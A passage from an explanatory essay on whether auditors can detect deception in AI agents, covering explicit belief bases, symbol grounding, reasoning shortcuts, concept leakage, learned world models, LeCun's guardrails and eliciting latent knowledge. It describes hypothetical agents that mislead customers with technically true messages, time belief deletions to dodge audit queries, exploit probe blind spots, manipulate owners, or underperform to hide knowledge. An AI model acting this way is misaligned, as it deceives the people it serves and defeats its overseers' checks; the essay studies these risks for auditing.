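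A shop agent could choose its messages by a similar search. It might try a thousand wordings on a model of how customers react and send the one with the fewest predicted cancellations. Its record would list each wording with its predicted number of cancellations. "We printed your label this morning" might score best because customers take it to mean that the parcel has left, but the record would not show that reason.

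### Letting a program do the reading

Defenders of explicit models can accept all of this and reply that no person needs to read the model. A program can search it, so the auditor only has to ask the right question. For the original shop agent, the question is short:

```
for each message the agent sent:
    if the belief base did not contain its content at that moment,
        report the message
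```

This is a strong reply. A computer could quickly run the query on 100,000 messages, and the result would include every message the agent didn't believe and no others. A probe misses some lies and flags many honest messages. The size of the belief base hardly matters, because a computer can easily look up one statement among millions. If the agent derives its beliefs from other beliefs, as Cyc does, the program can also print the derivation of a single belief, and the auditor can check that derivation without reading the other beliefs.

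The query would miss the agent that believes `shipped(17)` only while it sends the message. Another query could search the history for such short-lived beliefs. But somebody has to think of this trick before searching for it, and a designer who knew about the search could have the agent wait an hour before deleting the belief.

An audit program could also help check intention by repeating the earlier test on every message. It would delete one belief about the customer at a time, rerun the agent and check whether the message changes. With 20 beliefs about each customer, 100,000 messages would take two million reruns, which is realistic for an agent this small. However, the agent might have two separate reasons to expect Ana to misunderstand, either of which would be enough for it to send the message. Deleting only one would then change nothing. To rule out every such combination, the program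 would have to try up to $2^{20}$, or about a million, sets of beliefs for each message.

People also find it hard to come up with the right question. In a pilot study for the planning experiment, Fouilhé and colleagues found that untrained users often struggled to think of questions, so the researchers had a language model suggest some. In the main study, 62% of that group's questions came from the suggestions. Suggestions would also help an inexperienced auditor, but they could steer the audit towards problems the tool's designers had expected.

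A language model could translate the auditor's question into a formula. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that it's hard to tell whether such a formula matches the intended meaning without expertise in formal methods. Still, checking one formula is far less work than reading a million statements, and examples like PICK's would make it easier. But those examples come mainly from disagreements between candidate formulas. If every candidate classifies the printed-label message as honest, the auditor may never see a run that contains it, and so may never be asked whether it counts as deception. Better language models would make fewer translation errors, but the auditor would still have to decide what to prohibit.

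A query is enough to catch plain lies, provided that the agent's messages all come from the beliefs and plans on record and that `shipped` means the parcel has left. Misleading truths are harder to catch, and how much a query can help depends on how the agent represents its customers. The agent that tries out a thousand wordings might have a model that first predicts what customers will believe and then whether they will cancel. An audit program can then set the predicted belief to the truth for every wording and repeat the search. If the search no longer picks the label message, the agent had chosen it for the false belief it would cause. But the model might instead predict the cancellation rate directly from the wording, since that rate is all the shop needs. The program would then have no predicted belief to change.

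## Do the symbols in an explicit model mean what their labels say?

Nothing in the shop agent's program makes `shipped` mean that the parcel has left. The interpreter only checks whether two strings match, and the program would run just as well if a programmer replaced `shipped` with `zebra` everywhere. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this undermines the idea that explicit models are easier to interpret than neural networks.

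### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* uses the diagram of the season, the sprinkler, the rain and the wet pavement, with one more box for whether the pavement is slippery. Written as mathematics, the diagram is a product of probabilities:

$$P(x_1)\,P(x_2|x_1)\,P(x_3|x_1)\,P(x_4|x_2,x_3)\,P(x_5|x_4)$$

The labels have disappeared, and the same formula fits a completely different subject, which is also Wentworth's example:

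| Variable | In the garden | In the bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | Season | Season |
| $x_2$ | Sprinkler | Room temperature |
| $x_3$ | Rain | Exercise |
| $x_4$ | Wet pavement | Quality of sleep |
| $x_5$ | Slippery pavement | Productivity the next day |

The argument then goes like this:

1. The calculations in a causal model don't depend on its labels, and neither does the behaviour of a program that uses the model.
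2. Interpreting a system means working out what its internal parts correspond to in the world.
3. A label doesn't establish this. To find out whether a node labelled "tree" really tracks trees, someone has to do the same work as for an unlabelled neuron.
4. Causal and logical models are therefore no easier to interpret than neural networks.

Wentworth adds that unlabelled networks may even be safer in one respect, because nobody who looks at one imagines that they understand it.

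The complaint about labels goes back at least to 1976, when the AI researcher Drew McDermott, in his essay "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", mocked colleagues who named a procedure UNDERSTAND and then believed that it understood something. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". He advised renaming the procedure G0034 and seeing whether its programmer could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

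The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. He proposed connecting the most basic symbols to categories that the system learns from its senses, perhaps with a neural network, and building the rest from those. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can then work out what "zebra" means from a description. Harnad wanted to know how symbols could mean something to the system itself, but an auditor only needs `shipped` to be in the belief base when a parcel has left and absent when it hasn't.

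### What an auditor can see without the labels

McDermott's test is easy to try on the dishonest shop agent. Here is its lying plan with the meaningful names removed:

```
+!g4(C, P) : not b3(P)
   <- .print("Answering ", C);
      .send(C, tell, b3(P)).
```

An auditor who doesn't know what `b3` stands for can still see that the agent asserts `b3(P)` when `b3(P)` isn't among the agent's beliefs. That check only requires the same symbol to appear in the message and in the condition. The auditor can't tell whether the message is false, which depends on how `b3` relates to the parcel, or how Ana will understand it, which depends on how another program turns `b3` into English. Step 2 of Wentworth's argument therefore leaves out one part of interpreting a system, which is seeing how its parts affect each other. An explicit model shows this even with scrambled names.

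Tan Zhi Xuan, who works on probabilistic programming, makes a similar distinction between "structural interpretability" and "naming interpretability" in a comment collected in *All of xuan's Comments + Replies*. Another reply in the discussion under Wentworth's post concerns the procedure that uses the model. If researchers took a neural network apart and found that it was performing a known method of inference on a huge network of probabilities, that would be a great advance, even if nobody could read the probability network. With a system built on an explicit probabilistic model, researchers know the inference method from the start. Such a system also leaves less room for hidden computation, because everything has to go through the known procedure. In the shop agent, a belief can influence a message only by satisfying a plan's condition or filling in one of its variables, unless the plan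 calls outside code.

Other replies pointed out that how the parts were made matters. A programmer may write a part by hand, or engineers may train it for a job that people have defined, such as finding the edges of a road lane. Engineers can also train all the parts together for overall performance, and then nothing pushes a part towards a meaning that people would recognise. By the end, the participants roughly agreed that this is a difference of degree, but not on how large it is.

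Explicit symbols have a large advantage in a small hand-written agent, because an auditor can find out what `shipped(17)` means by looking up the code that adds it. If the code adds the belief when a scanner at the warehouse gate reads the parcel's barcode, then `shipped(17)` means that the gate scanner has read the barcode on parcel 17. This isn't quite the same as the parcel having left, since somebody may have carried it back inside, but the auditor knows exactly what to check next. No one can trace a neuron in a large language model to a barcode scanner in this way. Names in hand-written programs do drift from what they are supposed to represent, and this causes many ordinary bugs. If a software update made the label printer add `shipped(17)` too, the belief would often be false, but the auditor could find the line of code responsible.

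The interpretability advantage of explicit models shrinks as models grow. A later comment under *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* calls that title too strong, because a probabilistic model with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem. But the comment adds that nobody could interpret either model if they needed a trillion and a quadrillion. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* supports the point about very large models by arguing that networks are hard to interpret mostly because of the subject they learn about, not their structure. A model of the same subject in another notation would therefore present most of the same difficulty.

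Xuan's counterexamples were the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan (which simulates light to produce images) and GLEAMviz (which simulates epidemics). All are large symbolic models that people use and maintain, even though they may be too complex for any one person to understand. Steve Byrnes, who works on AI safety, agreed that useful models can be interpretable. He thought the writer gwern was exaggerating in saying that any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful. But he doubted that anyone could interpret a model with enough knowledge for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Such a model would have to include things like a great physicist's hunches, and he asked who would label those in English.

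People wrote each part of the game engine knowing what it was for, whereas Byrnes was worried about models learned by an algorithm. Wentworth's argument is therefore a serious problem for an agent whose symbols get their meanings from training, but only a minor one for the hand-written shop agent.

### When a network supplies the beliefs

Most things an agent might need to know aren't labelled in its input. A self-driving car has to infer "there is a pedestrian" from a camera image, and no programmer can write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Neuro-symbolic systems handle this much as Harnad suggested. A neural network turns the image into named concepts, and written rules turn the concepts into a decision.

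Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so developers usually train the network only on whether the final decisions are right. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain what can go wrong with a car that follows this rule:

$$\text{pedestrian} \vee \text{red\_light} \;\leftrightarrow\; \text{stop}$$

The network could learn to output `red_light` for a pedestrian and `pedestrian` for a red light. The car would still stop every time it should, and its training score would be perfect. But when it stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation would be a red light that wasn't there. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) named such cases reasoning shortcuts. The system applies valid rules and gets the right answers, but its concepts don't match their labels.

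The swap can become dangerous when someone changes the rules. Suppose the developers reuse the network in an ambulance that may drive through red lights in an emergency but must always stop for pedestrians. If somebody steps into the road during an emergency, the network outputs "red light" and the ambulance keeps going.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a formula for counting the ways a network can score perfectly. Let $g$ be the true situation, $\alpha(g)$ the concepts that the network reports, and $\beta$ the rule that turns concepts into a decision. In a simplified form, the number is

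$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big\}$$

The sum counts the possible ways of reporting concepts that always lead to the right decision. It assumes that the image determines the car's situation, and that the situation determines what the car should do.

The car can be in four situations: nothing ahead, a red light, a pedestrian, or both. When nothing is ahead, the network has to report neither, because any other report would stop the car. In each of the other three situations, it can report a red light, a pedestrian or both, and the car will stop. That gives $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ ways to score perfectly. In one of them the concepts match their labels, and the other 26 are shortcuts.

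### What rules shortcuts out

A shortcut isn't a sign of too little training. All 27 networks make the right decision in all four situations, so more images of the same situations won't separate them. Marconato and colleagues identify four things that affect the number of shortcuts: the rules, the situations in the training data, what the training rewards, and the design of the network. Applying their conditions to the car gives these counts, if all four situations appear in the training data:

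| What the developers add | Ways to score perfectly | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | Almost any confusion between the two concepts |
| A requirement that different situations get different reports | 6 | The two concepts can still swap |
| A second task, in which the car must stop only for pedestrians | 4 | `red_light` can be wrong when a pedestrian is there |
| A design in which each concept can depend only on the thing it is named after | 1 | Nothing |
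| The correct concepts for every situation | 1 | Nothing |

Developers can require the network to give different reports by making it reconstruct the image from its concepts. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of this remedy and of supplying correct concepts.

The design in the fourth row works well when the input can be split into one piece per concept. In one experiment by Marconato and colleagues, networks had to add two handwritten digits. Even with every pair of digits in the training data, between 82.9% and 100% of the networks with near-perfect training scores had learned a shortcut, depending on the method. When the researchers made the network read each digit separately, none had learned one. A street scene is harder to divide this way because the pedestrian and the traffic light are in the same picture.

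Gaps in the data can defeat that design too. If every pedestrian in the training images is crossing at a red light, the car should stop in all those images anyway, so the system can get a perfect score even if its pedestrian detector never reports anything. Marconato and colleagues tested this kind of gap by training on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. One method scored 99.3 out of 100 for its sums and 0.2 for recognising the digits. In another test, on a few digit pairs, learning addition alone gave a score of 0.0 for the digits, while learning addition and multiplication together gave at least 98.3. Many wrong readings of the digits give the right sums, but far fewer also give the right products.

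An auditor could use these conditions before looking at the network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) uses logic to check whether exactly one assignment of meanings satisfies the rules and other constraints. A program lists every assignment that does, and can then add constraints until only the intended one is left. When more than one assignment fits, the cause is usually a symmetry, such as the one between `pedestrian` and `red_light` in the stopping rule. Even a system that has learned the intended meanings may lose them if training continues. In an experiment in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, a system learned good concepts for its first task, then lost them during the second because a shortcut gave high scores on both.

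Systems trained on real driving data can easily learn shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues trained a system on dashcam images with 21 concepts and four possible actions. They chose DeepProbLog, which combines a neural network with probabilistic logic, because it guarantees that decisions obey the safety rules.

| Training | Score for actions | Score for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| On the right actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
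| On the right actions and the right concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| On the right concepts only, with the rules choosing the actions | 64.8 | 60.3 |

The system with the least accurate concepts chose the best actions, so a developer who compared these systems by how well they drove would pick it. Its decisions would still obey every rule, but the rules apply to the network's predictions, which may not match what is on the road.

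### When a symbol carries more than its name

A network may also use an accurate concept to pass on additional information. Researchers call this concept leakage, and it can happen whenever a later component performs better with information that the named concepts leave out.

Suppose the shop installs a camera at its loading dock. A network processes the video and adds `shipped(17)` to the belief base with a confidence between 0 and 1. Another trained component uses that number to choose the wording of the reply. The developers train both together to keep orders from being cancelled. Customers who have bought something expensive cancel more often, and the packaging is visible on camera. The network might come to report 0.98 for cheap goods that have left and 0.96 for expensive ones, and the second component could learn to write vaguer replies at 0.96. An auditor would see a correct belief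 with high confidence in both cases and have no reason to think that the number also indicated whether the goods were expensive.

Similarly, the loan summaries that Smith and colleagues discuss used a critical tone in place of the forbidden mention of nationality.

The driving results contain a possible sign of leakage. When Marconato and colleagues trained the network on the right actions as well as the right concepts, its score for actions was 3.4 points higher than with training on concepts alone, but its score for concepts was only 0.2 points higher. The concepts had become more useful for choosing actions without becoming noticeably more accurate. Some of them may have carried extra information about the right action, or the network may have made about as many mistakes as before, but on concepts that mattered less to the decision. An auditor would need a separate test to tell these explanations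 apart, such as checking whether the reported numbers predict the right action better than the true concepts do.

Rounding every confidence to "true" or "false" would remove the difference between 0.98 and 0.96, but the network could still use a belief that nobody checks. For example, if the belief base also has an entry for dented boxes, the network could report a dent on every expensive parcel.

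### Passing the honesty check with the wrong beliefs

The dock camera could also develop a shortcut. Suppose the shop has a rule that customers can't change their address once the label is printed or the parcel has left:

$$\text{label\_printed} \vee \text{shipped} \;\leftrightarrow\; \text{refuse the change}$$

This has the same form as the car's rule. If the developers train the network on whether the agent handled address changes correctly, `shipped` can come to mean "has a label" without lowering the network's score.

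Ana now asks about parcel 17, which is on a shelf with a label on it. The belief base contains `shipped(17)[source(percept)]`, so the agent runs its honest plan and tells her that the parcel has shipped. The query that compares messages with beliefs returns no mismatch. AJPF's proof that the agent asserts only what it believes is still valid, as is the stricter version requiring a current percept. Marconato and colleagues warn about the same problem in cars, where a proof that a vehicle always stops for pedestrians gives little assurance if `pedestrian` doesn't mean pedestrian.

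If the shortcut arose by accident, the agent is mistaken rather than deceiving Ana, as it was when the warehouse software had the wrong record. But suppose the developers also reward the network when customers keep their orders. A network that reports `shipped` too early then gets more reward than an accurate one, especially for customers who were about to cancel. Training could produce an agent that misleads exactly those customers. The agent would have no plan for lying in its library and no goal about what customers believe, and its records would show a sincere assertion every time.

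An auditor could use the signs by which Chen, Fang and colleagues tell deception from hallucination. One sign is that a falsehood becomes more likely when it benefits the speaker. If `shipped` is wrong for 1% of safe orders and 10% of orders at risk, something in the training has probably favoured the error. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of belief could also help, for instance if the system still books a courier for parcel 17 despite marking it `shipped`.

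An auditor can check `shipped` directly by looking at whether a parcel is still on the shelf, but a random sample may miss the problem. If 20 of every 1,000 parcels are labelled but haven't left, and the other 980 are either labelled and gone or unlabelled and still there, a network that detects only labels will be right about `shipped` 98% of the time. The auditor has to seek out those 20 parcels, which requires already suspecting that the network is detecting labels. `shipped` might instead have come to mean "wrapped in plastic" or "near the door", and a program that lists alternative meanings can include only concepts that somebody has already named.

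The auditor of the explicit agent now has much the same job as someone testing a probe on a language model, which is to find cases where two possible meanings would give different answers. The activations of the camera's network may even distinguish labelled parcels from departed ones. In that case, the truth about parcel 17 is in the system but not in its belief base, and extracting it is part of what researchers call eliciting latent knowledge.

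## Can an auditor read the world model that a system has learned?

The network behind the dock camera may contain the truth about parcel 17, but nobody designed it to store that truth in a particular place. Some newer systems have a separate component for predicting what happens next. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, calls this component a world model. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he defined it as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the next state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers also use the term for video generators and learned simulators. In the systems discussed below, each state is a list of unlabelled numbers.

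### What the separation gives an auditor

Suppose the shop's agent plans its replies with a learned world model. The agent encodes the dock footage and Ana's question as the current state, tries several replies in the model, and sends the one with the best predicted result. An auditor can rerun the model with a reply the agent didn't send and see how the prediction changes. The auditor can also compare old predictions with what happened. If the model predicted on Monday that parcel 17 would still be on the shelf on Wednesday, and such predictions are usually right, a message promising delivery on Wednesday looks suspicious.

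Steve Byrnes thinks this kind of separation is useful even when the contents are unreadable. In a discussion under his *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he imagines a world model and a value function that are each a mess of a trillion numbers. Researchers would still know where each is in memory, what it is for and how training updates it. Another participant warns that the labels could mislead, because the part that chooses actions may contain a specialised world model, and the part called the world model may do some planning.

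Some designs also only partly separate predicting consequences from choosing actions. *LeWAM* (2026) trains a single predictor to do both, so both tasks shape the same internal numbers.

Even if the world model has a clean boundary, the auditor has to find out which of its numbers, if any, represent "parcel 17 is on the shelf". Whether any do depends on what the model was trained to predict.

### Predicting only what matters for reward

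DeepMind's MuZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe its three parts:

1. A representation function turns the current situation $s$ into a latent state, $z^0 = h(s)$.
2. A dynamics function takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the next latent state and the reward: $(z^{k+1}, u^k) = g(z^k, a^k)$.
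3. A prediction function estimates the value of a latent state (the total reward to expect from there) and which moves look promising.

During training, MuZero runs the model forward for a few steps along a real game and corrects three kinds of error: in the rewards, in the values and in the suggested moves. Nothing in this training checks whether a latent state matches the board. The principle behind it is value equivalence, which in its "proper" form requires only that

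$$v^{\pi}_{\text{model}}(s) = v^{\pi}_{\text{world}}(s)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{ in some set }\Pi$$

A policy is a way of choosing actions, and $v^{\pi}$ is its expected reward. Two very different models can both satisfy the equation. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a modest smoothness assumption, reducing MuZero's training error also brings its model closer to satisfying the equation for the policy that MuZero follows.

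Suppose the shop's agent earns a reward if Ana's order is still open at the end of the week. Ana can't see the warehouse, so she reacts to each message the same way whether or not her parcel has left. The two situations then have the same rewards, values and best reply, so a MuZero-style model can represent both with identical numbers. If it does, no probe can recover the parcel's location from the model, because the information isn't there. If the agent had no other information about the parcel, it would be bullshitting rather than lying when it wrote "shipped". If late parcels led to cancellations that affected the reward in training, training would push the model to represent the two situations differently.

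A value-equivalent model may also be wrong about value. Jinke He and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on two small control tasks and the video game Breakout, then compared the learned models with the real environments. The models predicted rewards accurately over a step or two, but their errors grew with the number of steps and were larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. When the researchers ran a search in the learned model without the agent's policy to guide it, the search failed completely on two of the three tasks.

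An auditor would mostly want to ask about unlikely actions. If the shop agent nearly always writes "shipped" to customers like Ana, the auditor would want to know what would have happened if it had told the truth. The model might predict a cancellation simply because it has seen few honest answers. That prediction could still explain the lie if the agent had relied on it. But MuZero's search concentrates on moves that already look promising, so the agent may never have made that prediction until the auditor asked for it.

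### Predicting pictures, or a summary of them

The Dreamer family of systems learns by predicting observations such as camera images, so training pushes the model to represent everything that affects the image, including things that don't matter for the task. He et al. describe this as a waste of capacity, but it helps an auditor, who can turn a predicted state back into an image and look at it. If the predicted image for Wednesday shows parcel 17 on the shelf, the auditor can see that without decoding any numbers.

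But the picture can show only what the camera would see. If the parcel is behind a pillar, the model may have inferred its location from earlier footage without that location appearing in any predicted image.

LeCun prefers a third approach, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). In the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, argues that models that predict images have to predict every detail, including irrelevant ones. A JEPA instead encodes the present as $s_x$ and the future as $s_y$, and learns to make the following error small, where $a$ is an action and $z$ stands for whatever the present doesn't reveal:

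$$D\big(s_y,\ \text{Pred}(s_x, a, z)\big)$$

If an encoder turned every image into the same numbers, they would be easy to predict but useless, so the training also rewards encodings that carry a lot of information. The encoding should then keep what is predictable and drop the rest. LeCun told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that details that can't be predicted are "basically going to be eliminated from the representation". It is sensible to drop the flutter of a plastic sheet. But if the order in which clerks load parcels looks random on video, the encoder may also drop which parcel went first, and that may be what Ana is asking about.

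A JEPA has no decoder to turn its states into images, so an observer can't check what the encoder learned by looking at a reconstruction. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) calls the resulting difficulty of interpretation "a structural consequence" of the design.

Researchers can partly make up for this afterwards. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) trained a small decoder on the frozen states of such models, and the decoder's reconstructions became more accurate as it trained. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) used probes to read physical facts, such as positions, from the states. In a simple simulated task called Two-Room, a linear probe's readings had a correlation of 0.998 with the true values, compared with 0.907 for an earlier model.

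These probes worked because the researchers knew the true positions and could train on them. An auditor without such labels gets less help from theory. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a JEPA's states recover the real causes of what it observes "up to component-wise invertible transformations and permutation". If the distance between parcel 17 and the door is one of those causes, some number in the list will track it, but that number may be anywhere in the list, on any scale, and may fall as the distance grows. The auditor still has to work out what each number represents, which Wentworth thought was the real work of interpretation.

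### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun argues that systems built around such a model can be "controllable & safe" by design, "not by fine-tuning". His planned systems act only by solving an optimisation problem. They search for a sequence of actions that makes a total cost as low as possible:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\ C_{\text{task}}(s_T)+\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{guardrail}}(s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=\text{Model}(s_t,a_t)$$

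The first term measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal. The guardrail terms, which training can't change, penalise dangerous states anywhere along the way. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun compares the approach with aircraft safety, which also comes from careful engineering and regulation.

This idea is attractive for dealing with deception because a guardrail could penalise any predicted state in which Ana wrongly believes her parcel has left. It would apply to the true statement about the printed label as well as to a plain lie, because it concerns what Ana will believe rather than what the agent writes. None of the checks on the Jason agent covered both cases so simply.

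Byrnes objects that nobody knows how to write such terms. His post responds to LeCun's 2022 paper, which gives the AI a fixed "intrinsic cost" with drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, and social drives such as pleasure at people's joy. He argues that the nonsocial drives would lead a capable AI to seek control over people. For instance, an AI with a drive to keep its battery charged might sweet-talk its owners into recharging it.

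The paper gives little detail on how to build the social drives. Byrnes guesses that people would label video frames by how happy the humans in them look, and engineers would train a network on those labels and freeze it inside the cost module. The AI would then search for whatever scores well, which might include movies with strange textures that the frozen network mistakes for happy humans. A second problem is that the AI plans with a learned estimate of its future costs, and a search over unusual plans will tend to find those for which that estimate is wrong.

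Suppose the honesty guardrail uses a probe to read Ana's predicted belief from the model, and the probe misses one misleading message in a thousand. If the planner evaluates 10,000 misleading wordings, about ten will get past the probe without a penalty. If misleading her is the best way to keep her order, the planner will probably send one of those ten. A probe that worked well on randomly chosen messages could therefore fail on most of the messages the agent sends.

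A commenter pointed out that LeCun's cost module would receive the model's latent states rather than raw video. Byrnes replied that this might reduce one of the problems but would make labelling harder, because people would have to judge numbers that partly reflect how the AI interprets a scene. He also asked how a fixed module could keep reading states whose meaning changes as the world model learns. Another commenter suggested training separate networks to translate the states into text, and updating the world model slowly enough for people to keep up. These suggestions became a separate post, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*.

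The existing systems don't yet test these arguments. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's former team at Meta built, learned from over a million hours of internet video and 62 hours of robot data. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that it can control a robot arm without any data from that robot, and that it plans each action in about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes when planning with predicted images. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports LeCun's claim that such models can flag physically impossible events in a video. These results concern prediction and control, and show little about whether guardrails would hold in a system that talks to people.

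AMI Labs had raised $1.03 billion by June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). On its website, the company promises systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails" but doesn't say what the guardrails are. In September, one of its vice-presidents said the company was in a "research and building phase", ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a world model, developed by LeCun and colleagues at New York University, that adapts while it is planning. Adapting should help a robot when the lighting changes, but it could also make an auditor's readings out of date in the middle of a task.

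### The diamond in the vault

Both the guardrail and the auditor need a translator that turns the model's states into answers people can understand. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why it is hard to train one that can be trusted.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor uses the camera footage so far and a possible plan to predict what the camera will show. People judge the predicted video, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good to them. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera keeps showing it. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, and the task is to extract that information.

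The obvious method is to add a "reporter", a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also be right in harder ones. But at least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in training:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
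|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after clumsily covering the lens with a photo | An obvious photo | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering that nobody could spot | Diamond | No | **Yes** |

The direct translator outputs what the predictor's state implies about the diamond, while the human simulator outputs what a person would conclude from the video. Their outputs differ only in the last row, which can't be in the training data because people would label it wrongly.

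Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 training examples in a predictable way, the direct translator matches only 9,900 of the labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000. Training would then favour the human simulator, which reports what people already think.

Separating the world model from the rest of the system doesn't solve this. In the vault example, the predictor is already a separate component with a known job. For their test case, Christiano and colleagues even assume that it works as a network of probabilities with distinct nodes, much like Wentworth's sprinkler diagram. The reporter has access to all of it. But people think in terms of "the diamond is in the vault", while the predictor might have a node for what is at each point in space. Somebody has to find the mapping between the two, and a search for any mapping that fits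 people's answers may find the human simulator. *Prizes for ELK proposals* says that the researchers don't know how to do direct translation.

More sensors would help, and so would labels from people who had checked the shelf rather than watched the video. The shop can get such labels for parcels, since somebody can always walk over and look. Christiano and colleagues accept that such measures are sensible, but they want a method that would still work if an AI could find plans that defeat every sensor. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers change when the real situation changes but the video doesn't. A human simulator gives the same answer in both cases.

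Even a perfect direct translator would answer only some of the auditor's questions. Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider only questions about the outside world, not what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". The translator would report that parcel 17 is on the shelf, but not why the agent told Ana otherwise.

### Getting a world model out of any capable agent

An agent may have to learn a world model even if its designers don't build one in. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that this is true for a certain class of agents, and that an outsider can extract the model by watching what the agent does.

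The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them don't change.
- The agent has at least two actions. It accepts goals and always acts in the same way given the same goal and history.
- For every goal with up to $n$ steps, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance.

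The extraction works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it chooses. Suppose an auditor wants to know how likely customers are to keep an order after reading "shipped". The agent's goal requires it to press one of two buttons and then send this message ten times. If it presses the left button, it achieves the goal when at most $k$ customers keep their orders. If it presses the right button, it achieves the goal when more than $k$ do.

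If the true chance is 0.8, a competent agent presses right when $k = 7$, because the chance that eight or more customers keep their orders is about 68%. It presses left when $k = 8$, because the chance of nine or more is about 38%. The auditor tries different values of $k$, sees the agent switch at $k = 8$, and estimates the chance as 8/10, or 0.8, without looking inside the agent.

For a true probability $P$ of moving from one state to another after an action, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

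$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here is what the bound gives for some sample values:

| Steps in the goal, $n$ | Failure rate, $\delta$ | True probability, $P$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The third row shows that even an agent that often fails must have learned a good deal if it can handle very long goals. In the last row, the possible error is nearly five times the probability, so an agent can be good at achieving its goals and have learned almost nothing about rare events.

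Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the extraction on an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption, but the extracted models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A second theorem shows that this kind of extraction is impossible for agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the first theorem to more realistic settings and to less general agents.

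This makes the architectural distinction matter less. If every sufficiently capable agent contains a world model, the choice is between a model in a known place and one that an auditor has to extract. Extraction doesn't need access to the agent's internals, so it could work even if the developer keeps them secret. A built-in model is still more convenient, because the auditor can run it directly. The number of transition probabilities to extract also grows quickly with the number of states. The 20-state environment already has 2,000, and a warehouse described by 30 yes-or-no facts would have over a billion states.

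The theorem also assumes away the problem of the vault. The agent sees the full state, so nothing is hidden as the diamond is. The auditor describes goals using states that both already share, so there is no gap between their concepts. To apply the theorem to Ana's beliefs, the auditor would have to treat them as something the agent can see.

The extracted model also describes the environment rather than what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes such a model. They don't show that the agent plans with it, or make deeper claims about what the agent knows. They offer a variant that recovers the agent's own, possibly mistaken, model if the agent behaves nearly optimally by that model's standards. An agent that deliberately performed badly to hide what it knew would not meet this condition.

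The theorem doesn't cover intentions, because it takes the goal as given. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older methods. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behaviour and a world model. Their own method infers the world model from behaviour and a goal. Each method needs two of the three, but an auditor who suspects deception may have only the behaviour. The auditor can set the agent's goal during a test, but that doesn't establish which goal the agent was pursuing when it answered Ana.

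## What happened when an agent with explicit plans negotiated in natural language?

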